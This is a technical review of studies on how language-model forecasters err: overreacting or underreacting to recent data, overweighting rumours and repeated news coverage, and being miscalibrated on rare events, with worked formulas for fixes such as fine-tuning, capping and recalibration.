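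When the two larger reasoning models received every update since the question opened, instead of only the latest, their agreement with the crowd fell from 35% to 32% and from 34% to 30%. They more often changed their forecasts when the crowd's had not changed. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the models weighted every item equally or got distracted by the longer text, whereas human forecasters discount older news. Equal weighting would be nearly the reverse of recency bias. In *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, by contrast, recency bias was one reason adding news sometimes made forecasts worse.

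The study probably makes current AI forecasters look worse than they are. Its models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compared with 32 billion for Qwen3-32B. They also answered on a scale from 1 to 10, which was too coarse to show a small shift, while even a tiny move by the crowd counted as up or down. In the single-article test, the crowd could also have reacted to everything else that had happened since the question opened.

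### When models react too little

Whether a model reacts too much or too little seems to depend partly on how informative the latest data is. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (Zhang, Zhang and Zhao, 2025) found both errors in the same 11 models, none of which used extended reasoning, when they forecast the next day's demand for a product. In one condition, demand was stable apart from temporary daily ups and downs, while in the other, most changes lasted.

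The researchers estimated what share of the gap between actual and expected demand a forecaster carried into the next forecast. The right share was 0 when demand was stable and 0.94 when it was shifting. GPT-4's shares were 0.164 and 0.331, respectively. The table applies these shares to a forecaster who expected demand of 100 and then saw 120.

| Forecaster | Next forecast, stable demand | Next forecast, shifting demand |
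|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 100.0 | 118.8 |
| People | 111.8 | 117.8 |
| Llama 70B | 107.2 | 114.2 |
| Qwen 72B | 108.1 | 110.3 |
| GPT-4 | 103.3 | 106.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 103.0 | 105.2 |

The models responded more to the latest data when demand was shifting than when it was stable, but the difference was too small. Their forecasts were closer to the best forecast than people's were when demand was stable, but further from it when demand changed. A ministry using such a model to forecast asylum applications would prepare for too many arrivals after an ordinary busy month, and for too few after a war began in a neighbouring country.

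Model size has no consistent effect. In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) gave seven open models a series of coin flips and asked for the probability that the next would be heads. If every possible bias of the coin is equally likely at the start, the best estimate after 6 heads in 8 flips is (1 + 6) / (2 + 8), or 70%. The smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, while the larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. In the number-series test, by contrast, the smaller models overreacted when forecasting one step ahead.

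Models can also become less responsive to new evidence over a long interaction. In the repeated games in *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), models changed their beliefs less as the rounds went by, and the changes agreed less and less with Bayes' rule. Smaller changes alone could be reasonable for a player who has already learned a lot. An AI forecaster that follows one question for months might similarly keep an early view for too long.

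Models sometimes start from outdated figures. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) had four AI systems estimate US economic figures shortly before their official release. It traced the poor performance of one system, Qwen3-235B, to its repeated use of old figures as a reference point, which led to estimates with the wrong sign, such as a rise where there should have been a fall.

Other apparent cases of underreaction are harder to interpret. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), models given news sources and market prices produced less extreme probabilities than the market, particularly for outcomes priced as almost certain. The models may have given the evidence too little weight, or they may avoid extreme probabilities regardless of the evidence.

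### Correcting overreaction by fine-tuning

The easiest remedy is to tell the model to avoid the bias. Gao and colleagues tried two prompts with Qwen3-32B. Telling the model that it was "a sophisticated rational investor" made almost no difference. A paragraph that explained the bias and told the model to avoid it worked better. With that warning, the overshoot that accompanied an upward revision of 10 fell from 4.6 to 4.4 at ρ = 0, and from 2.6 to 1.5 at ρ = 1.

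They then fine-tuned the model, which means training it further, on about 30,000 examples made from simulated series. Each example paired past values with the best possible forecast. Using the next actual value as the target would have added noise, because even a perfect forecaster could not have predicted it exactly.

The method, called low-rank adaptation or LoRA, leaves the model's original weights unchanged and adds a small correction. If W is one of the model's large tables of weights, training produces two much smaller tables, A and B, and the model uses W + BA. For example, if W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it holds 25 million numbers, but B (5,000 by 8) and A (8 by 5,000) together hold only 80,000. Training cost a few hundred dollars.

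On new series of the same kind, an upward revision of 10 was now associated with an overshoot of 0.7 at ρ = 0 and 0.3 at ρ = 1, neither clearly different from zero. At ρ = 0, where the best forecast is always 0, the typical spread of the one-step forecasts fell from 19 to 4. The two-step forecasts improved less. Their spread fell from 21 to 12, but their average moved further from 0, rising from 3 to 6.

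Gao and colleagues did not test whether this training carried over to other tasks. For stock returns, they trained the model separately on data from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on data from 2016 to 2024. This fine-tuning corrected the recency bias. An extra 10 percentage points of return in the latest month now lowered the forecast by 1.2 points instead of raising it by 3.9. The forecasts also began to point weakly in the right direction. But the model became far too optimistic. Its average forecast, which had matched the actual average before fine-tuning, rose to 2.9% a month (about 41% a year), while the actual average was 1.1% a month.

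*Bridging Expectation Signals* (2026) also applied low-rank adaptation to models that played households and chief executives and had to combine two pieces of information into an economic forecast. The adaptation reduced but did not eliminate the models' errors in weighting the information.

Training a model this way would be harder for political questions, because nobody can calculate the best forecast for an election. A developer would have to train on the outcomes of many past questions instead. The stock results show that the developer would also need to check that the forecasts were still right on average. This kind of fine-tuning also requires access to the model's weights, which users of off-the-shelf assistants such as Copilot do not have.

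## Salience: how rumours and heavy news coverage move a forecast

Salience bias means giving vivid, prominent or much-repeated information more weight than its predictive value warrants. One news event can produce a single paragraph or a thousand articles, whereas each value in a number series appears once and counts as one observation. Salience bias overlaps with recency bias, since most prominent news is also new, but a forecaster can give too much weight to an old story that newspapers keep repeating.

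The human version of this bias is the availability heuristic, which the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in the 1970s. People judge how likely an event is by how easily they can think of examples, and vivid or emotionally striking events come to mind most easily. A language model does not recall news as a person does, but heavily covered events make up more of the text it reads. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three older models for a related error, in which the form of information affects a judgment regardless of its content. When the models compared two options, their preference depended on which came first in 30% to 66% of cases. Prompts meant to reduce the bias made almost no difference.

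### Forecasting with and without news

Karkar and Chopra tested the effect of news directly in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*. They collected about 10,000 questions from forecasting sites, removed trivial ones such as "Daily coinflip", and sampled 150 of the rest, 25 on each of six topics. Four models (GPT-5, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) answered every question twice, first from memory and then with up to ten news snippets from before the question was created. This gives 100 answers per topic in each condition.

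| Topic | Correct without news | Correct with news | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 47 | 59 | +12 |
| Sports | 52 | 59 | +7 |
| Politics | 67 | 68 | +1 |
| Geopolitics | 85 | 80 | −5 |
| Technology | 68 | 58 | −10 |
| Entertainment | 63 | 49 | −14 |
| All topics | 382 of 600 | 373 of 600 | −9 |

News made little difference to accuracy overall, but it helped with finance and sports and hurt with technology and entertainment. These differences are uncertain because one question changes a model's accuracy on a topic by 4 percentage points, and DeepSeek-R1 alone accounts for half of the fall in entertainment. GPT-5 did not become less accurate on any topic, and its correct answers rose from 94 to 99 out of 150. The combined total for the other three models fell from 288 to 274 out of 450.

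The Brier scores in the experiment are less reliable than these counts. GPT-4.1 scored 0.40 on geopolitics without news, although 88% of its answers were correct. Even if it had been barely confident in every correct answer and certain of every wrong one, it would have scored only 0.34. The calculation may sometimes have treated confidence in "no" as a probability of "yes".

### Headlines, rumours and a trucking show

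Karkar and Chopra describe three ways news misled the models and give an example of each. They do not report how often each happened.

The first is recency bias. On 11 June 2025, a model had to forecast whether the S&P 500 would be above 6,050 two days later. It gave a 34% chance without news, and 54% after reading that the index was "flirting with 6000" and that strategists had raised their targets. Two days later, the index was below 6,050. The news did give the model the current level of the index, which it had previously had to guess. But from that level, the index needed to rise 0.8% in two days. If it typically moves about 1% a day, the chance of that is closer to 30%.

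The second is rumour overweighting, or treating an unconfirmed report as settled. A model put the chance that US tariffs on China would exceed 150% by the end of June 2025 at 12% without news and 42% with it. The tariffs did not go that high. Karkar and Chopra describe this change as a flip from "no" to "yes", but the full answer in their appendix is still "no". They also attribute the change to headlines from late April and May, although the question dates from 11 April and the news search should have stopped there. Part of the increase was reasonable, because the snippets reported that tariffs had already reached as much as 145%.

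A rumour about a policy is often weaker evidence than it seems, because the policy has to get through several steps before the forecast's deadline. Suppose a newspaper reports that the cabinet of country X plans to postpone the election. If there is a 50% chance that the report is true, and a 40% chance that parliament would approve such a plan in time, the report supports a probability of postponement of about 20%. A model that considers only whether the report is true will output 50%.

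The third failure is definition drift, where news changes what the model takes the question to mean. Asked "Will MATS applications open in March?" without news, a model took MATS to be an academic programme that usually opened applications in March, and gave a 58% chance, which was on the correct side of 50%. The search then returned articles about the Mid-America Trucking Show, which has the same initials and more coverage, and the model took the question to be about the show and lowered its forecast to 35%. An official who asks about "the Commission" or "the Accord" runs the same risk, and writing out the full name should reduce it.

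### Ten articles, one report

Heavy coverage can mislead even when every article is accurate, because many articles may repeat one original report. Suppose an event starts with a 50% chance, and reports about it are right 65% of the time. One report that the event will happen raises the chance to 65%. Ten independent reports would multiply the odds by 0.65/0.35 ten times and raise the chance to 99.8%. But if nine of the ten reports were copied from the first, the chance is still 65%.

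Most coverage falls between these extremes. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, give a standard formula for numerical estimates whose errors follow a bell curve and are equally large on average. If ρ is the correlation between the errors, k reports are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Ten reports are worth ten if ρ = 0, about 3.6 if ρ = 0.2, 1.8 if ρ = 0.5 and one if ρ = 1.

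Telling a model to count each source only once can make its forecasts less accurate when the reports are independent. Shao and colleagues tested this instruction on four recent models with 2,976 invented cases, each containing three reports from each of two sources. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely those from one source depended on each other, so the correct probability was known. When the reports were independent, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the right answer without the instruction. With it, they were typically off by about 21 percentage points, because they followed it and ignored useful evidence. The instruction also made the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 less accurate when the reports were independent, but more accurate when they were copies.

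The best models can therefore combine related reports correctly when it is clear how the reports are related, but news articles rarely show this. A second report from the same press conference adds little to the first, while one based on an interview with a different minister may add a lot.

*The Corroboration Illusion* measured how the number of documents given to small models (7 to 8 billion parameters) changed their forecasts on real questions. The average forecast was 20% with no documents and 46% with three to five. Only 15% of the 500 questions resolved to "yes", so the forecasts made with three to five documents were probably much too high, although some of the gap could be justified if events with more coverage happen more often.

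Comparing the same questions with search on and off gives clearer evidence of harm. With search, the average forecast of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, rose from 33% to 49%, and its Brier score worsened from 0.159 to 0.250, which is what a forecaster would score by always answering 50%. The articles contained useful information, because the model became slightly better at telling events that would happen from those that wouldn't. The main problem was that the articles inflated its probabilities, including for events that rarely happen. This may be because journalists write much more often about governments that might fall than about secure ones, so each extra article tends to add an argument for "yes".

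Each of two changes improved the Brier score. A stricter article filter, combined with a prompt to consider base rates, brought it to 0.184. Taking the median of separate forecasts, one from each document and one made with no documents, brought it to 0.222, and the researchers say this method removed the effect of document count. Both versions still did worse than the same model without any news.

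### Whether models consider the source

*The Corroboration Illusion* found that the named publisher made no difference to the forecasts. A set of test articles moved the average forecast by about 21 percentage points whether the label named a major news agency, an obscure website or one of the most common outlets. The system summarised articles as bullet points before forecasting, and the summaries may have omitted the publisher's name. A system whose forecasts don't depend on the publisher is vulnerable to false reports, since anyone can publish on the open web.

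*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, 2026) tested 13 open models with invented sources that directly contradicted each other. The models preferred information from governments and newspapers to information from individuals and social media, but repeating the claim from the less credible source was enough to reverse this preference. The paper's correction reduced this repetition bias by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the original preferences.

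A model may also recognise the better source without using that knowledge. *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026) asked 13 models to choose between the claims of two disagreeing sources, then swapped the sources' track records. Qwen3.8-27B identified the more reliable source 99.5% of the time, but the swap had no overall effect on its choices. GPT-6 Sol chose the source with the better record every time. However, whether the reports came from independent evidence changed GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 percentage point, compared with 70 points for GPT-5.4. The track record may have been enough to determine GPT-6 Sol's choices.

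### Coverage that leans one way

Reliable sources can still mislead a forecaster if they concentrate on one side of a story. Khandoga, Kostiuk and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Propagation in LLM World Models*, examined 65 prediction markets on whether one side in the Ukraine war would take or hold a particular place by a given date. Three models forecast the market price a week ahead. With only basic market information, they overestimated Russian success by an average of 2.0 percentage points. Adding English-language news, a war map and traders' comments raised the overestimate to 3.4 points. Phrases such as "if Russia succeeds" appeared 23 times in the models' written reasons, while "if Ukraine succeeds" never appeared.

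When the added material pushed a forecast towards Russian capture, the push was wrong 64% to 72% of the time. That figure probably overstates the problem, because only three of the 65 markets ended in "yes". Most prices therefore had to fall eventually, and an upward push from any cause would often have been wrong. But the same kind of material did not make forecasts about diplomacy worse, which suggests that the war reporting itself had some effect. Adding Ukrainian military sources reduced the average overestimate only slightly, from 3.4 to 3.2 points.

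### Frontier systems with better search

Newer models that run their own searches usually benefit from news. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on 287 questions with a forecast date of 1 July 2026. Search improved every model, by an average of 3.4 points on the Brier Index. It moved the average Brier score from worse than 0.25 to better than 0.25 on 41 questions, and did the reverse on 11.

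The largest gains were in technology and culture, which are close to the topics where news harmed forecasts most in Karkar and Chopra's experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest that the best evidence on a product launch or film release is often on a company, regulator or industry website, which a search limited to news articles may miss. Geopolitical forecasts got slightly worse on average, perhaps because so much of the coverage is commentary and competing predictions. There were only 15 geopolitical questions, though, so this is weak evidence.

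Rumours still misled some of these models. One question asked whether India would launch Gaganyaan G1, an uncrewed test flight, by 15 September. The launch did not happen by then. With only a news archive to search, no model gave more than a 40% chance. With web search alone, four models gave between 50% and 75%. Two of the four cited a launch window relayed on social media and gave it more weight than newer guidance from the head of the programme, who expected a launch at the end of 2026 or later. When the models could search both the archive and the web, only two stayed above 30%.

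In another case, the models gave a 72% to 99% chance that Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million in its opening weekend. It took $43.1 million, less than every published forecast, so searching for industry forecasts could not correct the error. Wang and colleagues also found a mistake similar to definition drift. Some models read about the long production schedule of a gold coin bearing Donald Trump's likeness and applied it to every Trump coin, so they missed a $1 coin that came out sooner.

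Recent models can also be sensitive to a single article. *One Fabrication Is Enough* includes a control test that placed one extra genuine article at the top of a model's reading material. On prediction-market questions, this moved the forecast to the other side of 50% in 17% of cases, compared with 7% in repeat runs without it. Some of those changes may have been justified, since a genuine article can contain important news.

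Nobody appears to have tested whether the number of articles still inflates the forecasts of frontier systems. One could test this directly by giving a system one report, then the same report plus nine rewritten copies, and checking whether its forecast changes.

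## Overconfidence, hedging and the misjudging of rare events

A model can find the right articles, weigh them sensibly and still assign the wrong probability. A forecast of 95% is overconfident if the evidence supports only 80%, while a forecast of 60% when the evidence supports 85% is an example of hedging, or staying too close to 50%. A developer can correct either error, but needs to know which one the system makes because the corrections move probabilities in opposite directions.

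### Measuring calibration

*Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026) writes perfect calibration as

P(y = 1 | p = q) = q, for every q

where p is the forecast and y is 1 if the event happens. Nobody can check this value by value, since a forecaster might say 37% only once. Researchers therefore group similar forecasts and compare each group's average forecast with the share of its events that happened. On a graph, these points form a reliability curve, which for a calibrated forecaster follows the diagonal.

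The table does this for Claude Opus 4.5, using results from *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025). Nel's benchmark, KalshiBench, tested five models on 300 questions from the US prediction market Kalshi. The models were given only each question and the rules for resolving it, and the prompt told them to be calibrated. The table merges Nel's ten groups into five.

| Forecast | Questions | Average forecast | Share that happened | Events expected | Events that happened |
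|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 68 | 10% | 19% | 6.8 | 13 |
| 20–40% | 73 | 30% | 34% | 21.5 | 25 |
| 40–60% | 70 | 50% | 34% | 35.0 | 24 |
| 60–80% | 53 | 69% | 64% | 36.6 | 34 |
| 80–100% | 36 | 91% | 69% | 32.6 | 25 |

The forecasts were overconfident, with the lowest too low and the highest too high. Someone who prepared for events in the top group as if they were 91% likely would have been wrong about three times as often as expected.

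Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the table to one number. It is the average gap between forecast and outcome, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n / N) × |average forecast − share that happened|

Here n is the number of questions in a group and N is the total. Adding up the differences between the last two columns and dividing by 300 gives the same result: (6.2 + 3.5 + 11.0 + 2.6 + 7.6) / 300 = 0.103. The groups were off by about 10 percentage points on average.

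That figure depends on the grouping, because some opposite errors cancel when groups are merged. With ten groups, Nel gets 0.120. Even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would typically get an ECE of about 0.04 with five groups on 300 questions like these, because the number of events in each group varies by chance.

ECE also does not measure discrimination. In the tournament Metaculus ran in late 2024, the top bot and the Pros were both well calibrated, but the Pros were more accurate because they discriminated better.

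Nel's results for some of the other models are less trustworthy. The prompt asked for the probability of "yes". GPT-5.2 answered "no" to 231 questions, yet the published data contain only one forecast from it below 50%. It apparently gave its confidence in its own answer, and the scoring treated this as the probability of "yes". That mistake would give even a well-calibrated model a very large calibration error. It undermines GPT-5.2's reported ECE of 0.395, and with it Nel's conclusion that extended reasoning worsens calibration. GPT-5.2 was probably still overconfident, since 28% of the answers it gave with more than 90% confidence were wrong.

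### Calibration across questions and models

Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, ran a larger test of this kind, with 3,000 questions from Polymarket and again no search. They split the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

The Brier score equals calibration error minus resolution plus uncertainty. Calibration error is the average squared gap between forecasts and observed frequencies across groups of similar forecasts. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate events that happen from those that don't. Uncertainty is the score of someone who always answers with the base rate. For Claude Opus, on questions resolved after mid-2025, the Brier score was 0.012 − 0.034 + 0.215 = 0.193.

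Perfect calibration would have improved this score by only 0.012. The larger problem was that the model's forecasts, made without news, rarely distinguished events that would happen from those that wouldn't. But 0.012 is an average of squared gaps between forecast probabilities and observed frequencies. Its square root is 0.11, so the typical gap was about 11 percentage points, similar to the error in the KalshiBench table. A calibration problem that barely affects a benchmark score can therefore matter a good deal to someone reading a single forecast.

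An average can also hide opposite errors. Suppose a model is overconfident about elections and underconfident about economic data. Pulling all its forecasts towards 50% would improve the election forecasts and worsen the economic ones. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, tried a correction that adjusts forecasts separately for each source of questions.

Calibration may also depend on the information a model is given. The models in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* received news and market prices, and many had small calibration errors, whereas Opus had to answer the KalshiBench questions from memory. In *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents* (2026), four frontier systems made similar predictions for the tournament's 104 matches but differed sharply in calibration. An official choosing between two systems with similar accuracy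 would also need to compare their reliability curves, preferably on questions like the official's own.

### Forecasts of scientific advances

Language models show some of their clearest overconfidence on questions about science, which matter to governments deciding what research to fund. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 4,760 advances from January 2024 to March 2026. The natural science advances came from the journals *Nature*, *Science* and *Cell*, and the AI advances came from lists of prominent papers and from benchmark leaderboards. The models had to predict whether an advance would happen by a given date, which technical approach would achieve it, and when it would happen.

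The models correctly answered 45% to 53% of the yes-or-no questions about advances made after their training cutoffs, while always answering "no" would have scored 57%. The models' calibration errors ranged from 0.16 to 0.31. For example, a model that is 70% sure on average but right only half the time has an error of 0.20.

Two of the same models were well calibrated when choosing between four technical approaches. GPT-5.4 chose correctly 79% of the time, with a calibration error of 0.033, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 70% of the time, with an error of 0.022. The other four models had errors of at least 0.2 on this task too. So a model can be well calibrated about how a discovery will be made but badly overconfident about whether it will happen.

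The yes-or-no questions were unusually hard because the researchers made the false ones by altering details of real findings. In one pair about opioid drugs in mice, GPT-5.4 answered "no" to the real finding and "yes" to an altered version. Accuracy near 50% is understandable on such pairs, but a calibrated model would also have assigned probabilities close to 50%.

Searching for older material helped but left a large gap. Wu and colleagues also gave people and GPT-4o the same evidence about 100 advances in AI. People answered 73% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, and the model answered 52.5% correctly. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the comparison shows little about current models. Many of the events had already happened when the people took part, although the researchers told them to skip any they recognised.

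When asked for dates, every model tended to predict ones that were too late. The median error ranged from four months for Llama 3.3 to 26 months for GPT-4o, and was 6.5 months for GPT-5.4. For example, the models had to predict when the best score on OSWorld-Verified, a test of AI agents that operate computers, would reach 83%. The score was 79.6% in April 2026 and reached 83% in May, earlier than any of the models had predicted. A ministry that relied on such dates might fund a fast-moving field too late.

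The selection of questions exaggerates this delay, because the test includes only advances made by March 2026. An advance that could reasonably have come at any time between 2025 and 2030 is left out if it had not come by then. Even a good forecaster would therefore look late on average.

### Capping extreme forecasts

The simplest protection against overconfidence is a cap, a rule that forecasts may not go above, say, 95% or below 5%. After its autumn 2025 tournament, Metaculus surveyed 39 bot makers, 29 of whom had won prizes. Eleven of the winners capped their forecasts, including seven of the top 15. Among winners, capping correlated more strongly with score (0.48) than any other practice in the survey. This evidence is modest because it comes from a single tournament, and because developers who cap their forecasts may also be more careful in other ways.

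A cap can help because of the scoring rule. On Metaculus's logarithmic scale, raising a forecast from 95% to 99% gains 100 × ln(0.99 / 0.95), or 4 points, if the event happens, and loses 100 × ln(0.05 / 0.01), or 161 points, if it doesn't. Going to 99% therefore raises the expected score only if such forecasts are wrong less than about once in 40 times. A bot that sometimes misreads a question, or mistakes an old article for a new one, can easily be wrong more often than that.

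A cap also makes forecasts less useful to anyone interested in unlikely disasters. Murphy's system keeps its forecasts between 2% and 98%. If a dam has a 0.1% chance of failing this year, the lowest figure the system can give is 20 times too high. This hardly matters in a tournament, but a government comparing a thousand dams would get the same 2% for a sound dam and for one ten times as likely to fail.

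### Hedging and how to correct it

Bridgewater's *AIA Forecaster* report finds language models too cautious rather than overconfident, so that an event with a true probability of 85% might get a forecast of 60%. The researchers think this probably comes from post-training, where human raters may reward cautious answers. Changing the prompt did little to correct it.

Their two examples are not very convincing, because a single outcome cannot show that a forecast was too low. In one, OpenAI's o3 gave a 60% chance that an index of US corporate bonds would rise over a month. It did rise, but it had risen in about 61% of past months, so 60% was close to the base rate. In the other, o3 gave a 97% chance that César Cielo would still hold the 50-metre freestyle world record a month later, and wrote that it had lowered the figure from 98% as a hedge. That month included the Paris Olympics, when the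 record was more likely to fall than in an ordinary month.

The better evidence is that pushing forecasts away from 50% made them more accurate across hundreds of questions. The method works on the odds, which are the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. It takes the logarithm of the odds, multiplies it by a constant, and converts the result back to a probability. With a constant of √3, or about 1.73, a forecast of 0.70 changes as follows:

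- The odds are 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33, and their natural logarithm is 0.85.
- Multiplying by 1.73 gives 1.47.
- The new odds are e^1.47 = 4.34, so the new forecast is 4.34 / 5.34 = 0.81.

The same operation can be written as

new p = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ), with a = 1.73

This correction leaves a forecast of 0.50 unchanged and raises 0.60 to 0.67 and 0.90 to 0.98. It lowers forecasts below 0.50 symmetrically, so 0.30 becomes 0.19. It is a simple form of Platt scaling, a standard method that can also shift all forecasts up or down.

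On 498 questions from ForecastBench, stretching improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts of 20–40% and 60–80%. The researchers took the constant from earlier work on combining forecasts to avoid overfitting to their own test. When they instead estimated the correction from a different set of questions, the score was 0.1104, still better than without correction.

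Stretching also improved the superforecasters' median forecasts on the same benchmark, with a best constant of 1.72. Because the superforecasters are human, this suggests that post-training is not the whole explanation. Combining forecasts can itself make the result too cautious. Suppose two runs of a model both start at 50%, and each finds a different piece of evidence that raises its forecast to 70%. Their average is 70%, but if the two pieces of evidence are independent, someone who had seen both should multiply the odds (2.33 × 2.33 = 5.44) and forecast 84%. The AIA Forecaster combines ten runs, so this could explain some of its apparent hedging.

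### When stretching does harm

Moving a forecast from 0.70 to 0.81 improves the Brier score if events given a 70% chance happen more than about 76% of the time, because the actual frequency is then closer to 0.81 than to 0.70. Otherwise the score gets worse. If a system is already calibrated, pushing its forecasts toward 0 or 1 makes it overconfident.

Stretching forecasts away from 50% does more damage when a system is already overconfident. Suppose events that a model gives a 90% chance happen only 70% of the time, much like the top group in the KalshiBench table. The average Brier score for these forecasts is 0.25, no better than always forecasting 50%. Stretching the forecasts to 98% worsens the score to 0.29.

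Stretching also magnifies the error in any forecast that starts on the wrong side of 50%. If a system forecasts 40% for an event that then happens, stretching the forecast to 33% worsens its Brier score from 0.36 to 0.45. A system that generally leans towards "yes", a bias the next section examines, would often start on the wrong side, and needs its forecasts shifted down more than stretched.

Murphy's results show that the benefit of recalibration varies between models. Ordinary Platt scaling added 1.5 points to the Brier Index of a system based on Kimi K2.5 without market prices, and 0.7 points with them. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it brought no clear overall gain. A developer who changes the underlying model has to measure calibration again, because a scaling constant that suited the old model may make the new one's forecasts worse.

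A developer may have reason to stretch a system's forecasts away from 50% and then cap the result. The system's forecasts of around 70% may be too cautious while its forecasts of 99% are too confident, perhaps because it sometimes misunderstands a question completely. Choosing well how far to stretch and where to cap takes a long record of past forecasts, and the record is shortest for the least likely events.

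### Rare events in simulated worlds

If a model gives a 2% chance of a coup in each of 50 countries, one coup is the expected result, but none or two would also be unsurprising. Checking whether 2% was right would take many more such forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *ForecastBench-Sim* avoids this problem by using simulated worlds that researchers can replay.

The main test of rare events uses Micropolis, an open-source version of the original SimCity, with no player in charge. The researchers run a city for 20 or 30 game years, then write a report on its population, traffic, crime and past disasters. A model reads the report and forecasts events over the next three to ten game years. The researchers then restart the city from the same moment 1,000 times, each with different random numbers. If an event happens in 15 of the 1,000 replays, its true probability is about 1.5%.

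Twenty-four models answered the same questions about 15 cities. On the 940 questions about events with a true probability above zero and no higher than 5%, every model's forecasts were too high on average. The true probabilities averaged 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts ranged from 5% to 30%. More capable models overestimated by less. Eight of the 24 models did worse than a simple base rate taken from the other cities.

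The results were similar in FreeCiv, a strategy game in which computer-controlled civilisations compete. Average forecasts for rare events ranged from 0.13 to 0.34, while the true probabilities averaged 0.02. For events of middling probability, the models' forecasts were too low on average. The forecasts correlated only weakly with the true probabilities (0.19), so unlikely and likely events got fairly similar forecasts.

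These tests probably understate how well the models would perform in careful use. The researchers requested the lowest reasoning setting each model supported, or a limit of 1,024 tokens (word fragments) for models that took a token budget instead. Four models offered neither control. Each Micropolis prompt also contained 50 yes-or-no questions. The size of the overestimate varied with details of how the researchers asked the questions.

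Choosing questions because their true probability is low also makes forecasts look too high. Suppose that 100 countries are safe, with a 1% risk of a coup, and 20 are fragile, with a 50% risk. Using the available reports, a forecaster correctly identifies 90 of the safe countries but mistakes five fragile ones for safe. The average risk in this apparently safe group of 95 is 3.6%, and the average risk in the remaining 25 countries is 30%. A forecaster who gives each country the average for its group is perfectly calibrated. Yet the average forecast for the 100 countries that really are safe is 6%, six times their true risk.

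Some of the overestimate in the simulations must come from this effect, because the models read only a partial report while the replays start from the complete state of the world. It cannot easily explain average forecasts as high as 0.30, or why a third of the models did worse than a base rate on the same questions. In a disease simulator from the same benchmark, a standard epidemic formula that used only figures in the report beat 17 of the 24 models at forecasting the spread of infection. Better forecasts were therefore possible from the information the models had. (The benchmark's tests of conditional forecasts and of vaccination campaigns belong with the effects of policy, in a later section.)

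The same distinction explains why KalshiBench seems to contradict the simulations. Claude Opus 4.5 made 36 forecasts below 10% on KalshiBench. They averaged 5%, but 19% of the events happened, so these forecasts were too low. KalshiBench groups questions by the forecast, while the simulations group them by the truth. A forecaster who often confuses safe cases with dangerous ones can overestimate the risk in cases that are truly safe and still be too confident when it calls a case safe. An official sees only the forecast, so the KalshiBench grouping better shows how far to trust a forecast of 5%.

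### Why the Brier score hides these errors

If an event has a true probability of 0.015 and a model forecasts 0.10, the error adds (0.10 − 0.015)² ≈ 0.007 to the model's expected Brier score. This would barely change its leaderboard score. But if the event is a flood that would cause $10 billion in damage, the expected damage is $150 million, while the forecast implies $1 billion, nearly seven times as much. A government that used this forecast to budget for flood defences could spend far too much on this risk and too little on others.

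If the true probability of a flood is 0.015, a forecast of 0 worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.0002, about a thirtieth of the penalty for a forecast of 0.10. Yet a government relying on the forecast of 0 would conclude that it needs no flood defences. A developer who trains or selects systems by Brier score therefore has little reason to make sure they estimate small risks accurately.

*ForecastBench-Sim* therefore scores rare events with a logarithmic measure, called excess bits:

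q × log₂(q / f) + (1 − q) × log₂((1 − q) / (1 − f))

where q is the true probability and f is the forecast. Saying 0.10 when the truth is 0.015 costs 0.087 bits. An error of the same size in the middle of the scale, saying 0.50 when the truth is 0.585, costs 0.021 bits, although the two errors have the same Brier penalty. A forecast of zero for an event that can happen has an infinite penalty. The prompt for the Micropolis questions told the models that the Brier score would apply, however. An honest forecast is the best strategy under either rule, but the researchers have not tested whether naming the other one would change the models' answers.

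### Ranges that stop too low

Planners often need a range instead of the probability of a single event. A health ministry might ask how many measles cases to expect this winter and how bad it could plausibly get. Forecasters can answer with percentiles, such as a 75th percentile that the outcome should exceed only 25% of the time.

In FreeCiv, models forecast quantities such as how many cities a civilisation would capture. At 150 turns ahead, outcomes exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 56% of the time. The range between a model's 5th and 95th percentiles should have contained 90% of outcomes, but contained between 22% and 77%, depending on the model.

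The researchers then looked for the same error in real records of measles in US states, for seasons that began between 1928 and 1962. At 20 weeks ahead, the number of cases exceeded the models' 75th percentiles 82% of the time, averaged over 28 models. For every model, this happened more often than the expected 25%. A ministry that provided enough hospital beds for the 75th percentile would have expected to run short in one season out of four, but would have run short in about four out of five.

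A forecast range can miss because it is too narrow or because the whole range is too high or too low. In FreeCiv, the ranges missed at least partly for the second reason. Most quantities grew strongly after the report ended, and almost no cities had changed hands by then, so the models had little sign of these changes. A simple forecast that added the average change seen in other games beat every model. Epidemics can also grow very quickly, so the models may have underestimated growth in both cases. If so, widening the range equally in both directions would raise the upper estimate but leave the central one too low. A planner could instead compare the forecast with how much similar outbreaks grew from the same stage, and move the whole range up if the forecast shows less growth.

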